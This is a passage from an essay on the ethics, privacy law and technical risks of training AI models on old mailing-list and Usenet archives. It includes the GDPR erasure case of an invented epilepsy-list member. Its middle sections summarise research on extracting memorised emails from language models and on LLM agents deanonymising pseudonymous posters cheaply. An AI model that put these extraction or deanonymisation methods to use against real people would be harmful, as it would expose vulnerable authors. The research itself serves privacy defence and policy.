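Defenders reply that search engines also copied archives wholesale for profit, and that some authors welcomed this. *Twenty Years of W3C Mailing List Archives* describes how Dan Brickley, advising a W3C group in 2006, sent his notes to a mailing list so that Google would find them. But a search engine leads readers back to the post and its author, and participants at the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe pointed out that AI training offers no such exchange. The comparison is therefore more convincing for authors who only want their knowledge to spread than for those who,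 like Brickley, want people to find the original.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that developers do not need authors' consent, not that they gave it. Its legal version also relies on one country's law. The draft *FAQ* notes that fair use varies internationally and that courts have often interpreted it narrowly, which is why the IETF collects explicit licences from its contributors.

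### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, developed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), explains why people can reasonably object to a use of information that was never secret. In her account, information always passes between people in some social setting, such as a clinic, a workplace or a group of friends. Each setting has norms about who the information concerns, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a symptom in confidence but doesn't expect the doctor to confide in return, as a friend would.

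Her next premise is that a new practice presumptively violates privacy if it breaks those norms, however easy the information was to obtain. To overcome that presumption, defenders of the new practice have to show that it serves the purposes of the setting, and wider moral and political values, better than the old one did.

Suppose a member of a support list describes the side effects of a drug. The other members are in a similar position and may answer with their own experience. If a company trains a model on the post, the subject, the sender and the kind of information stay the same, but the recipients are now the company and, if the model repeats any of the post, the model's users. These recipients are not expected to share anything of their own in return. On Nissenbaum's theory, the developer then needs a justification other than the page having been public.

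A critic can answer that open mailing lists never had a norm against unknown readers. Strangers could always read, keep and quote the posts. If the norm allowed anyone to do this, training does not break it.

Nissenbaum's defenders can reply that this confuses what the software allowed with what people expected. W3C's experience supports them, as it built an approval system because posters did not expect a public archive. People on its lists also distinguish between settings. Connolly, for example, asked members to get permission before quoting or forwarding a collaborator's email in public, unless the collaborator had sent it to a publicly archived forum. That request also supports the critic, because it implies that members may quote archived mail without permission.

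Medical researchers face a similar question when they study email lists. *Ethical issues in qualitative research on internet communities* (Eysenbach and Till, 2001) advises them to judge whether a group's members see it as private. It suggests considering whether people must register to read the group, how many members it has, and what its norms and purpose are. By these tests, a support list of 30 people that requires registration is private even if anyone can register, while a standards list with thousands of readers is public.

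Most measurements of what people expect come from platforms other than mailing lists. For *"Go Away"*, Hudson and Bruckman (2004) entered online chatrooms and recorded how people reacted to being studied. Participants threw them out of about 63% of the rooms where they announced the study, compared with 29% of the rooms where they said nothing. Only four of 766 people gave permission when asked. For *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed 268 Twitter users. Most had not known that researchers used public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first, though their answers depended on who was doing the research and why.

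These results make it hard to assume that people who post in public accept every later use of their posts. They are weaker evidence about mailing lists, because the chatroom participants may have resented the interruption more than the recording, and neither study asked about training a model. A survey that asked people who posted to technical, political and support lists specifically about training would be more useful than any of this work.

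### Letting the list decide

A third position, which list communities have developed more through practice than theory, is that developers should respect a decision about training if a list's members and administrators reach it through a procedure the members accept. One reason is that an archive is a joint product. Members quote and answer one another, so one person's decision about a thread nearly always affects someone else's words. Another is that members and administrators understand what their list is for, and they already decide who may post, what the archive keeps and who may read it.

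Lists make such decisions differently. Touch describes the postel.org lists as "closer to a republic than a democracy", meaning the manager sets the rules in the interest of the list after discussing them with its owner. Debian's developers have voted on whether to open their private archive.

The main objection is that a list cannot give away what belongs to its individual members. Debian recognises that authors keep their copyright. Most programmers may not mind training, but their view is not consent from a member who described a breakdown to explain a missed deadline. Nottingham and Krishnan make a related point about robots.txt, that a site's administrator may not let the people who wrote its content express their own preferences.

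Supporters can reply that a group may restrict the use of its archive without owning every message, and that its rules can require each author's consent. This is a good answer for an active list, but it does not help when the administrator has died and the members have scattered. One host's refusal also would not control the copies that other hosts already keep.

### Two corpora with different terms

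Bevendorff and colleagues, who built the Webis Gmane corpus, acknowledged that distributing email raises ethical problems. They based the corpus's academic-only terms on exemptions in European data protection law. They also pointed out that Gmane's policy was to accept only lists whose users were comfortable with the public reading their emails. But the corpus contains mail from 6.4 million sender addresses, and a policy about lists cannot establish how each author felt. The policy also concerned only reading, which is a smaller permission than training.

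The seller of the Usenet corpus described earlier also relies on the fact that the posts were public. It says that removing duplicates, cleaning the text and choosing what to include created a derivative work with its own legal protection. Under the seller's terms, buyers may not pass the corpus on or use it to identify or profile the people in it.

US copyright law protects an original selection or arrangement of other people's material, but this protection covers only what the compiler added and doesn't change the authors' rights in their posts. Calling the corpus a derivative work could weaken the seller's case, because the right to make derivative works normally belongs to the original author. A buyer therefore gets the seller's permission to use the collection, but the seller's description of its rights doesn't include permission from the authors.

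The seller's terms are also oddly unbalanced, because the seller can enforce a contract over the collected posts, while posters who wanted to limit the use of their own words had only a header that most archives could ignore. The academic team did not ask for the posters' consent either, but its terms at least keep the corpus closer to the ways people already used public discussions.

### The positions applied to four cases

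All three positions allow training on the kernel patch, because its author published it, expected strangers to reuse it and licensed them to do so. An author might still complain that a model can produce similar code without the copyright notices that the kernel's licence requires people to keep when they redistribute the code. That complaint is about licensing and has little to do with privacy. kernel.org makes crawlers solve puzzles but also offers complete copies of its archives. Its operators evidently object to the load on their servers, but their view of training is unclear.

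A members-only archive that later opens is a much harder case. Debian came close to opening one, the archive of debian-private, a list for its developers. Debian's *General Resolution* (2005) began as a proposal to publish posts of lasting interest once they were three years old. A team would contact the author and anyone quoted, and give them four to eight weeks to comment. It would honour an author's refusal, but an author who missed the request after changing address would have lost the chance to refuse. An amendment limited the plan to future posts. Voters preferred the amended version by 150 to 108, but nobody carried it out.

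In 2016 the developers repealed it. Debian's *General Resolution* (2016) allows people to publish their own posts, but other people's only with the explicit consent of everyone who wrote the material. Voters preferred this rule, 148 to 71, to an alternative that would have kept a route to wider publication.

If such an archive did open without its authors' agreement, the argument for free use would lose its first premise, because the authors did not publish their posts. A defender would have to argue that access alone is enough, which would also justify training on a leak. Under contextual integrity, a later change in the settings does not remove the need for a justification, because members wrote in confidence. Letting the list decide gives a less stable answer, since a majority would have approved the release of old confidential posts in 2005 if 22 of the 150 voters had switched sides.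 The 2016 rule is better because it lets the group set the procedure and leaves the final decision to each author.

All the consent signals leave a gap when one poster quotes another. Suppose Pete Kowal marked his objections to cryonics with X-No-Archive, and Lindgren quoted them in a reply she was happy to have archived. Her permission covers only her own sentences. Someone who thinks public posts are free to use would see no problem, since Kowal knew that list members quote one another. Under contextual integrity, much depends on whether members of that list normally respected the header when they replied. A list could settle the matter with a rule like Debian's, which also requires the quoted author's consent.

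Developers could avoid most of this difficulty by removing quotations before training. Bevendorff and colleagues' program identified 99% of quoted lines in their test. Removing quotations would take Kowal's words out of the corpus if he had refused archiving, and would lose little if he had allowed it, because his original message would still be there. Some replies, however, make no sense without the text they answer.

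The positions differ most over the 1994 post about depression. Its author used an open Usenet group, so the argument for free use permits training on the post without special treatment. Eysenbach and Till's tests give conflicting results, because anyone could read the group without registering, but its purpose was mutual support. The author may also have expected the post to disappear, since many servers deleted posts after a limited time and the archive that Google later bought did not yet exist.

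A developer who accepts Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity could argue that posts to a support group help a model respond well to people in distress, which is close to the group's purpose. The developer would need evidence of this effect and a reason why the model needs names and identifying details to achieve it. The developer can't realistically ask the group for permission, because most Usenet groups had no owner, and whoever posts there now has no special authority over what a stranger wrote in 1994. The original poster could not have refused a use that did not yet exist, but under an opt-out system a developer may treat that silence as permission.

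## What training exposes about vulnerable authors

Someone who wrote about depression on Usenet in 1994 has more to lose from training than someone who wrote a kernel patch. A model might repeat the post, help someone link the poster's pseudonym to a real person, or learn a caricature of people with depression from what they wrote at their worst moments. Researchers have measured repetition using emails, and linking using forum accounts and interview transcripts. Caricature is harder to measure because it concerns a whole group, so there is no single passage or name to check.

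### Who counts as vulnerable

An author is vulnerable if their post reveals something sensitive, such as an illness, an assault or a sexual orientation, or if they were a minor or in crisis when they wrote it. An author is also vulnerable if being identified now would seriously harm them, for example by threatening their work, custody of a child or physical safety.

These tests identify different people as vulnerable. A 14-year-old who asked a programming list for help in 1998 and signed with a school's name revealed nothing sensitive, but was too young to judge what a permanent archive might mean. Ruth Lindgren's signature names her town, Duluth, which is harmless unless she moved there to escape a violent partner. A post that criticises a government may be safe until its author moves to the country it governs.

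A developer can apply the tests only in part. Software can search for words about illness or abuse, but most posts don't give the author's age, and a 1994 post doesn't show what its author would lose today. An author who describes an emergency counts as in crisis, but a gloomy or confused post is not enough, because a stranger can't diagnose someone from a few paragraphs. The purpose of the list is often a better guide. A developer could treat everything in a survivors' group as sensitive without assessing any of its members.

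### Repeating a post

Researchers usually test memorisation by taking a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, giving the model the first 50 and checking whether it produces the other 50. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so each passage either passes or fails. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this version can miss memorised text. In one example, a model that chose at random among the likely tokens, as many products do, had a 16.2% chance of producing the true continuation. The simple test missed this passage because the model ranked one correct token second most likely.

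Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate a probability for each passage. At every step, the model gives the correct next token some probability. Multiplying these together gives *p*, the chance that one attempt produces the entire continuation. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

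1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.01 and someone makes 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 299 attempts it reaches 95%.

The person making the attempts must still recognise the real passage. Anyone can check a phone number by calling it, but there may be no way to check an account of an assault. A hundred attempts might yield one real account and 99 invented ones that look just as plausible. The invented ones can also do harm if they name a real person.

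A model can continue a text correctly without having memorised it. One that had never seen Lindgren's first message could still complete "My mother thinks I have joined a" with "cult". In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should run the same test on similar text from outside the training data. They asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to continue Wikipedia passages for ten tokens. It reproduced unseen passages about 24% as often as passages from its training data, so roughly a quarter of its apparent memorisation was guesswork.

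In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) ran a test on email with such a control. They tested four Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, on 10,000 passages from the Pile's Enron emails. The control was 2,000 legitimate emails from a spam-filter test dataset, which the models had not trained on. The table shows how often the models reproduced a 50-token continuation exactly. The second column uses the simple test, and the third counts every passage that a model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing in one attempt.

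| Parameters | Enron, most likely tokens only | Enron, at least 1 in 1,000 | Control emails, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.74% | 1.92% | 0% |
| 2.8 billion | 1.81% | 3.53% | 0% |
| 6.9 billion | 2.86% | 5.16% | 0% |
| 12 billion | 3.84% | 6.52% | 0% |

Exact matching misses passages that differ from the original only by a comma or a corrected typing error, though these could expose an author just as much. When the researchers allowed up to five token changes, the largest model's rate rose to 7.80%, or 780 of the 10,000 passages. This is a minimum, because their method can miss some near-copies. None of the control emails passed, even with changes allowed. They came from a different collection, so they are not a perfect match for Enron's, but guesswork is very unlikely to explain the 780 successes.

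The rate also depends on how many times the attacker tries. Hayes and colleagues used the same models and another 10,000 Enron passages, and estimated that an attacker with unlimited attempts would extract about 16% of the passages from the largest model.

A mailing list archive could have a much lower rate, because the Enron collection contains many duplicates that the Pile's developers did not remove. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues say this may be why the rate was about four times the 1.88% they found for a similar-sized OLMo 2 model on Wikipedia. The test also gives the model the 50 tokens before the target, and anyone who has those tokens will often have the rest of the message too. The results don't separate sensitive passages from routine ones, so the 780 may include many standard notices. But the rate rose with every increase in model size, and 12 billion parameters is small by current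 standards.

### Why quotation may raise the risk

Each reply that quotes a post adds another copy of it to the archive. Hayes and colleagues studied phone numbers that appeared more than once in the Pile and found that the more often a number appeared, the more likely a model was to reproduce it.

Quoted copies are seldom exact, because email programs add angle brackets and members trim what they quote. Models may still memorise the quoted message. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that near-copies may account for some of the memorisation that researchers have attributed to exact repetition. If so, 30 replies that quote a disclosure on a support list could have some of the effect of 30 exact copies.

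Email programs usually introduce a quotation with a line such as "Ruth Lindgren wrote:", so each reply may repeat the author's name along with their words. People tend to quote the part they are answering, so on a support list the most painful sentence in a post could be the one copied most often.

These experiments did not use quoted replies, so the size of the effect on mailing lists is uncertain. Removing quotations before training should reduce the risk but would not eliminate it. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the research, reports that models also memorise text with little or no duplication.

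### Linking a pseudonym to a person

Many people who post about illness or abuse use a pseudonym, which protects them partly because identifying someone takes a lot of work. An investigator might have to read hundreds of posts, collect small clues and search for a person who fits them all. Language models can now do much of this with little human effort.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well an AI agent could identify the people behind online accounts. To know the right answers without exposing anyone, they started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent, which had web access, to name each person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all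 the others. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

In further tests, the researchers set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right. Given a LinkedIn profile and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, it found the right account for 45.1% of 987 people. An older statistical method found the right account for 0.1%. The researchers also split Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart and treated each period as a separate account. The system matched about a third of the 5,000 users to their later accounts, from among 10,000 candidates.

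The system did much worse with only film discussions, matching 2.8% of users across different Reddit communities. With the required accuracy lowered to 90%, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who has posted to a support list for years may therefore be much easier to identify than someone who posted once.

Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, withholding the participants' identities. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 33 transcripts in which the scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be correct, though they could not be certain. Lermen and colleagues also describe AutoProfiler, a 2025 system by Du and colleagues that inferred personal attributes from pseudonymous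 activity with 85–92% accuracy, but people still did the final search for a name by hand.

These results may overstate the danger to careful authors. The Hacker News users had chosen to make their identities public, so they had probably revealed more about themselves than someone trying to hide. The scientists had described research that they may also have published. But people on support lists often mention their families, their towns and the dates of major events, which can be just as revealing. The tests also used models, such as GPT-5.2, that are no longer the strongest available.

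A wrong answer can do serious harm too. When the agent in the first Hacker News test gave a name, it was right about 90% of the time. At that rate, one in ten of the people it named as having written posts about abuse would not have written them. A test on mailing lists should therefore include authors the system is not looking for. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) has a suitable design, although it uses articles instead of emails. In its targeted test, half of the articles come from people who are not targets, which shows whether the agent wrongly attributes a stranger's work to a target.

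Linking does not require the model to have trained on the post. In these experiments, the researchers supplied the posts or a summary of them, and training gave the model a general ability to interpret clues. Lermen and colleagues suspect that their models had also seen Reddit and Hacker News during training, but performance improved when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that memory does not fully explain the results. Leaving a support list out of a training dataset would reduce the risk that a model repeats its posts, but would do little against linking while the archive remains public.

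### What coded addresses leave visible

Dataset builders often replace email addresses with codes. Some use hashing, which turns an address into a string of characters that cannot simply be reversed. Replacing the address can still hide very little, as the invented record below shows. Its layout follows the sample rows of the Usenet corpus described earlier.

```
author: Ruth Lindgren <user.4e91c07ab2@mail.example>
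text:   [email] (Pete Kowal) writes:
        > Freezing wrecks the cells. Nobody comes back from that.

        It damages them, yes. Whether somebody can repair the
        damage in 200 years is a different question.

        --
        Ruth Lindgren, Duluth
```

The record hides part of Lindgren's address and all of Kowal's. It still gives her full name twice, her town, her email provider and Kowal's name beside his opinion, so a reader can tell who wrote the message without the address.

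The code can even make identification easier. If the same address always produces the same code, it connects every post sent from that address. Someone who used a full name in a group about printers and a nickname in a group about abuse would have the same code in both.

According to the corpus's listing on Hugging Face, 99% of the checked files were free of email addresses and other violations. The check covered addresses, encoded files, duplicate identifiers and what the seller calls sensitive content, such as passport and credit card numbers. It did not cover names, so a signed account of an assault could pass.

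Removing names and signatures would be a real improvement, especially against casual searches. But Lermen and colleagues removed names and links from the Hacker News profiles, and their agent still identified two-thirds of the users from what remained.

### Learning a group from its worst moments

A model can also harm people without repeating their posts or revealing their names. People write to support lists most when they need support, and many write less or leave when life improves. Suppose a list has 100 members. In a 30-day month, ten are in crisis and post every day, while the other 90 post once each. The ten write 300 of the 390 messages, or 77%. A model trained on the archive would learn from text that makes the group appear to be in almost constant crisis, although 90% of its members were not.

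The model might then treat anyone who mentions the same diagnosis as fragile or unreliable. A user who mentions having depression while asking how to negotiate a pay rise might receive a crisis line number instead of advice. That could affect people who have never posted to a mailing list, and removing names from the archive would not prevent it.

However, leaving these posts out could make the caricature worse, because the model would then learn about survivors and patients mainly from journalists, doctors and strangers, whose accounts have their own distortions. Support lists also contain ordinary conversation, jokes and practical advice from people who have lived with a condition for years. A developer could keep more of this material and limit how many messages come from any one member or month.

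The extraction and linking experiments cannot detect whether a model caricatures a group of people. Researchers could give a model pairs of requests that are identical except that one mentions a diagnosis, and compare the answers. They could also compare the model's descriptions of a group with a survey of its members. Either method could reveal a caricature, but tracing it to a particular archive would require training models with and without that archive.

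### When exposure serves the public

In 1996 Nick Bostrom, then a student in London, sent the Extropians list an email that contained a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. In January 2023, by then an Oxford professor known for his work on threats to human survival, he published the email himself in *Apology for an Old Email*. He explains there that he had heard someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material and wanted to act first. He calls the email disgusting, and says that it did not represent his views even then and that he apologised within 24 hours of sending it.

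News reports followed, including The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom Oxford Philosopher Admits Writing Racist N Word Email*. Oxford University investigated, and Bostrom's page quotes its August 2023 conclusion that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

Bostrom was an adult when he wrote the email and was not describing an illness or asking for help, but its exposure harmed him. The public still had a legitimate interest in it. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connects it to the influence of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority. Elon Musk has called longtermism a close match for his own philosophy. Bostrom has also written about genetic enhancement, and critics have described some of his ideas as eugenicist. People assessing those ideas could reasonably want to know what he had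 once written about race, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to know who posted about depression in 1994.

Bostrom argues that the list's messages would probably have been best "buried and forgotten", and he feared that people would use selected passages to smear others. That concern is reasonable, since an old email can mislead readers who don't see what came before and after it. But he was well known enough to publish his own account, and news reports carried his apology along with the email. A private person whose old post resurfaced would be unlikely to get the same hearing.

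A person searching the archive prompted this disclosure, and no language model was involved. A model trained on the same archive might give even less context, because Bostrom's email and his apology the next day would normally be separate documents, and the model could memorise one without the other. The public interest in his email gives a developer no reason to expose the other people who wrote to the list.

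## Removing a post from archives, datasets and models

Bostrom responded to the threat of exposure by publishing his old email himself. Most people would rather have their old posts removed. If a post concerns their health, European law often gives them a right to request its removal, but that right becomes harder to use each time the post is copied.

In an invented case, a Dutch student named Anneke Visser told an epilepsy mailing list in 1998 about her seizures and the drug she took for them, and signed with her full name. The list had about 400 subscribers. In 2001 the Dutch patients' charity that ran it put the archive on the web. By 2026 Visser is a teacher. A parent at her school has found the post, and Visser wants it removed.

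### The list's own archive

The charity decides first whether to remove the post. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the archive, even though the post was written twenty years before the law began to apply. Under Article 17, the right to erasure, an organisation must delete personal data in some cases, such as when it had no lawful basis for using the data, or when the person has objected and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.

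Without Visser's consent, the charity would probably claim a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful and real, the charity must need the data to pursue it, and Visser's own interests must not outweigh it. Preserving patients' advice to one another might meet these conditions. But the GDPR also forbids organisations to use health information unless a specific exception applies.

The most obvious exception, for data that a person has "manifestly made public", very probably doesn't cover Visser's message, which she sent to 400 subscribers three years before the archive went online. Under a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to let the general public see the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, cites the judgment in its brief discussion of the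 exception in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Someone who sent the same words to an open Usenet group would find it harder to argue that the exception doesn't apply.

Article 17 itself lets an organisation refuse erasure if it needs the data for freedom of expression, or for research or archiving in the public interest that erasure would seriously impair. The GDPR's preamble links public-interest archiving to bodies with a legal duty to preserve records, so a national library might qualify, but a charity that runs a list server probably would not. A university could invoke the research exemption for a corpus like Webis Gmane, but it would struggle to show that losing one of the corpus's 153 million emails would seriously impair its work.

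Visser must also show that she wrote the post, but her student email account closed decades ago. An organisation that cannot tell who its data is about can wait to act on a request until the person supplies identifying information. An author who used a pseudonym may therefore have to reveal their real name to get a post removed.

If the charity agrees, it can delete the web page, the index entry and the stored original, which the software could use to rebuild both. On a git-based archive, an administrator must also rewrite the repository's history.

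W3C asks new posters for permission before archiving their messages, while Debian's terms and the Linux kernel's contributor certificate allow those projects to keep messages they already hold. Such terms cannot override GDPR rights, but the kernel's operators would have a good reason to refuse a patch author's removal request, since they need to know who contributed which code.

### Mirrors and quotations

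Because the charity published the post, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies that Visser wants them erased. The charity doesn't have to make them comply. Each mirror's operator decides separately, and the GDPR may not apply to an American volunteer who offers no service to Europeans.

US federal law grants no general right to erasure. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask businesses to delete information collected from them, but it generally excludes non-profits and information that people have lawfully made available to the public. A volunteer in Ohio could probably keep Visser's post without breaking any privacy law.

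Former subscribers also have copies of the post. Archive operators sometimes fill gaps from donated mailboxes, so a volunteer who restores the epilepsy list in 2030 could put the post back by accident. The charity could prevent this on its own server by keeping the deleted message's identifier and rejecting any copy with that identifier.

Suppose three members quoted Visser when they replied. Deleting her message leaves her name and her drug in their messages. The charity also decides what to do with those messages, but here it must weigh the other members' freedom of expression. It could delete only the quoted lines, which would remove most of what identifies her. One reply might still begin "Anneke, my daughter had the same reaction", and an administrator would have to read the thread to find that line.

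### Common Crawl and the corpora made from it

Deleting the page from the charity's site keeps the post out of Common Crawl's new crawls but doesn't change the old ones. If eight of those captured Visser's message and the three replies, there are 32 archived pages to find. Common Crawl decides what to do with its own files, but it has no control over copies that others have downloaded.

Developers who built datasets from those crawls must decide separately whether to remove the post. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (draft, July 2026) explain that when one company collects web data and a separate company trains on it, each is in principle responsible for its own use. Visser would therefore have to write to each company. She cannot do that without knowing who has her post, so the guidelines recommend, as good practice rather than a requirement,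 that developers publish a searchable list of the web addresses they collected, with dates.

A developer who accepts a poster's removal request can search the dataset for her sentences, delete the matches and release a corrected version. Searching for her email address would fail in a dataset that replaced addresses with codes, and searching for her name alone would miss quotations that don't name her.

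One of the guidelines' examples resembles Visser's situation. A developer collects forum posts that go back 20 years and contain no direct identifiers. Contacting every author would take disproportionate effort, so the developer may publish a notice instead, but should also take protective measures, such as leaving out pages on which people are directly identifiable. Visser's signed post is such a page. Under the guidelines, neither publishing something online nor the absence of a robots.txt file counts as consent to scraping.

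### What the law requires once a model is trained

Visser can have a right against the model itself only if it still holds personal data. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a trained model is not automatically anonymous just because it consists of numbers. To treat it as anonymous, a developer must show that people using reasonably likely means have only an insignificant chance of obtaining training subjects' personal data from it, whether through an attack or by accident. Extraction tests like those on the Enron emails therefore have legal consequences. If a model passes, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, because the model holds no personal data for Visser to have erased.

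If it fails, regulators can act even when the person has made no request. The opinion lists fines, erasing part of a dataset and, where that is impossible, erasing the entire dataset or the model if doing so is proportionate. One old post is unlikely to justify erasing a model, though a developer who knowingly trained on thousands of support lists would be in a weaker position.

Health data create a further difficulty. The opinion cites the Court of Justice's view that if someone collects mixed data in bulk and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item makes the whole operation unlawful unless an exception applies. Read strictly, this would rule out almost any large web crawl.

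The 2026 guidelines draw on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines. The court held that the ban on using sensitive data binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a result. The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can sometimes apply to a developer who collects sensitive data incidentally despite trying to avoid it. That developer must filter before collecting, delete sensitive data when a person makes a plausible request, test whether the model reveals such data, and block it from the output.

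The comparison is imperfect because a search engine can remove one result and leave the rest alone, but a model has no entry for Visser that a developer could delete. The guidelines acknowledge that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's commentary, welcomes this acknowledgement but objects that the requirements do not always take the difficulty into account. The guidelines remain a consultation draft, on which the EDPB invited comments until 30 October 2026.

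EU governments want to settle part of this in legislation. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents them, agreed its position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the text would state expressly that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI. They could not deliberately collect health data. A company that found health data in its training data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

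That rule would let a developer delete Visser's post from the dataset, keep the model and install a filter. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that an earlier draft gave re-engineering a model as an example of the disproportionate effort that would excuse a developer from erasing data.

The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), it objects that the new legal basis would cover data people entered decades ago, and that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply to any use of data. The criticism is reasonable for ordinary personal data. According to a Council of the EU summary, the European Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas the existing right on which the Council relies requires people to give reasons based on their own situation. For health data,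 however, the duty to delete or block goes further than the safeguards noyb criticises.

None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027. Negotiations can start only after that.

### Retraining, unlearning and filters

The most reliable way for a developer to take Visser's post out of a model is to delete every copy from the training data and train again from the beginning. Retraining takes weeks even for an open model like Olmo 3, so no developer will do this for one person. Developers can instead collect removal requests and delete those posts before training the next model. The old model remains in use until they withdraw it, and if they have published its weights, they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

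Developers use machine unlearning to try to get the same result without starting again. They adjust the existing model so that it becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text, often while training it on other text to preserve its abilities. It is hard to tell whether this has worked. Suppose unlearning cuts the chance that one attempt produces Visser's post from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. An attacker's chance of getting the post within 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 1%, but with 10,000 attempts it is back to 63%. A test that checks only for her exact words would also miss answers that reveal in other words that Anneke Visser has epilepsy.

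Unlearning can also harm other people's privacy. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that unlearning can make it easier to work out whether other items were in the training data. The EDPB treats unlearning that guarantees deletion as a possible result of technical progress, and asks for output filters in the meantime.

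An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. A developer could install one within days to stop the model from repeating Visser's sentences. The filter can only recognise those sentences if the developer keeps them or a coded fingerprint of them, and it may miss a paraphrase. Blocking her name would catch more, but would also block answers about anyone else called Anneke Visser. Anyone who runs a published model on their own computer can leave the filter out.

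### How one removal affects other people

Even complete retraining has a side effect. Borkar and colleagues studied it in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then gave it 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and counted how many of the addresses appeared in its answers.

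In the first experiment, the researchers trained ten models on progressively more people's addresses. The first was trained on 10% of the addresses, the second on the same 10% and another 10%, and so on. When the models chose at random among likely tokens, the one trained on half the addresses revealed 57, and the one trained on all of them revealed 283, almost five times as many. Adding data also made the addresses already in the smaller sets easier to extract, by a factor of up to about 7.5. In 41 of 45 comparisons between two models, the one trained on more data leaked more of the addresses that both had been trained on.

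The researchers then deleted every address the model had output from the training data, retrained from the same starting point and repeated the prompts. The new model did not output the deleted addresses, but it did output others that the first model had not. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the prompts produced no more addresses, and different prompts might still have produced some. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also caused the retrained model to output new ones.

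In every trial, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than five further models trained with nothing deleted, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the result. The newly exposed addresses were already close to extractable in the original model, which could predict them unusually easily. They became extractable once the most easily extracted addresses were deleted.

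Training on similar text can also make an address extractable later. Some addresses could not be extracted just after the model had seen them, but could be after it trained on other addresses that shared a name or part of one. The researchers found 177 such cases. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, the address could no longer be extracted in all but 10 of them.

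The researchers ran these experiments on a small, old model, inserted the addresses during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and removed them in batches. The results do not show that withdrawing one post about epilepsy from a trillion-token dataset would expose anyone. But they give developers a reason to repeat extraction tests after each round of removals, using everyone's data, not only that of the people who complained. They are also a reason to leave a sensitive list out altogether, which protects its members without making some safer by putting others at risk, and adds fewer personal details that could expose people elsewhere in the data.

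### The case for keeping the post

Archivists have good reasons to resist deletion. Suppose Visser mentioned her dose, and a nurse on the list replied that it was dangerous. Without her post, the warning makes little sense, and a reader might apply it to the wrong drug. On technical lists, an old argument is sometimes the only explanation of why a program or a standard works as it does.

The loss to history could be even greater. Medical journals from 1998 record what doctors thought of epilepsy drugs, but not how patients lived with them, as the list does. If only people who are embarrassed or well advised withdraw their posts, historians will get a distorted picture of the group. Powerful people could also use deletion to remove evidence of what they once said or did, which is why Bostrom's email and Visser's post should be treated differently.

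These arguments support keeping the conversation, but they seldom depend on the author's name. The charity could replace "Anneke Visser" with "Member 112" in the header, the signature and every quotation. The nurse's warning would still make sense, and a parent who searched for the teacher's name would find nothing. The protection is imperfect, because an AI agent like the one Lermen and colleagues tested can often identify someone from the remaining details. If Visser had also mentioned her university and the date of an accident, the charity would need to make those details less specific too.

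Pseudonyms might also change a developer's legal duties. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. But Cornelißen describes a new provision under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), from Iceland's Data Protection Authority, summarises separate guidelines under which anonymisation depends on whether someone could single out a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about them. A developer whose models are good at these tasks will find it hard to claim that it cannot identify anyone.

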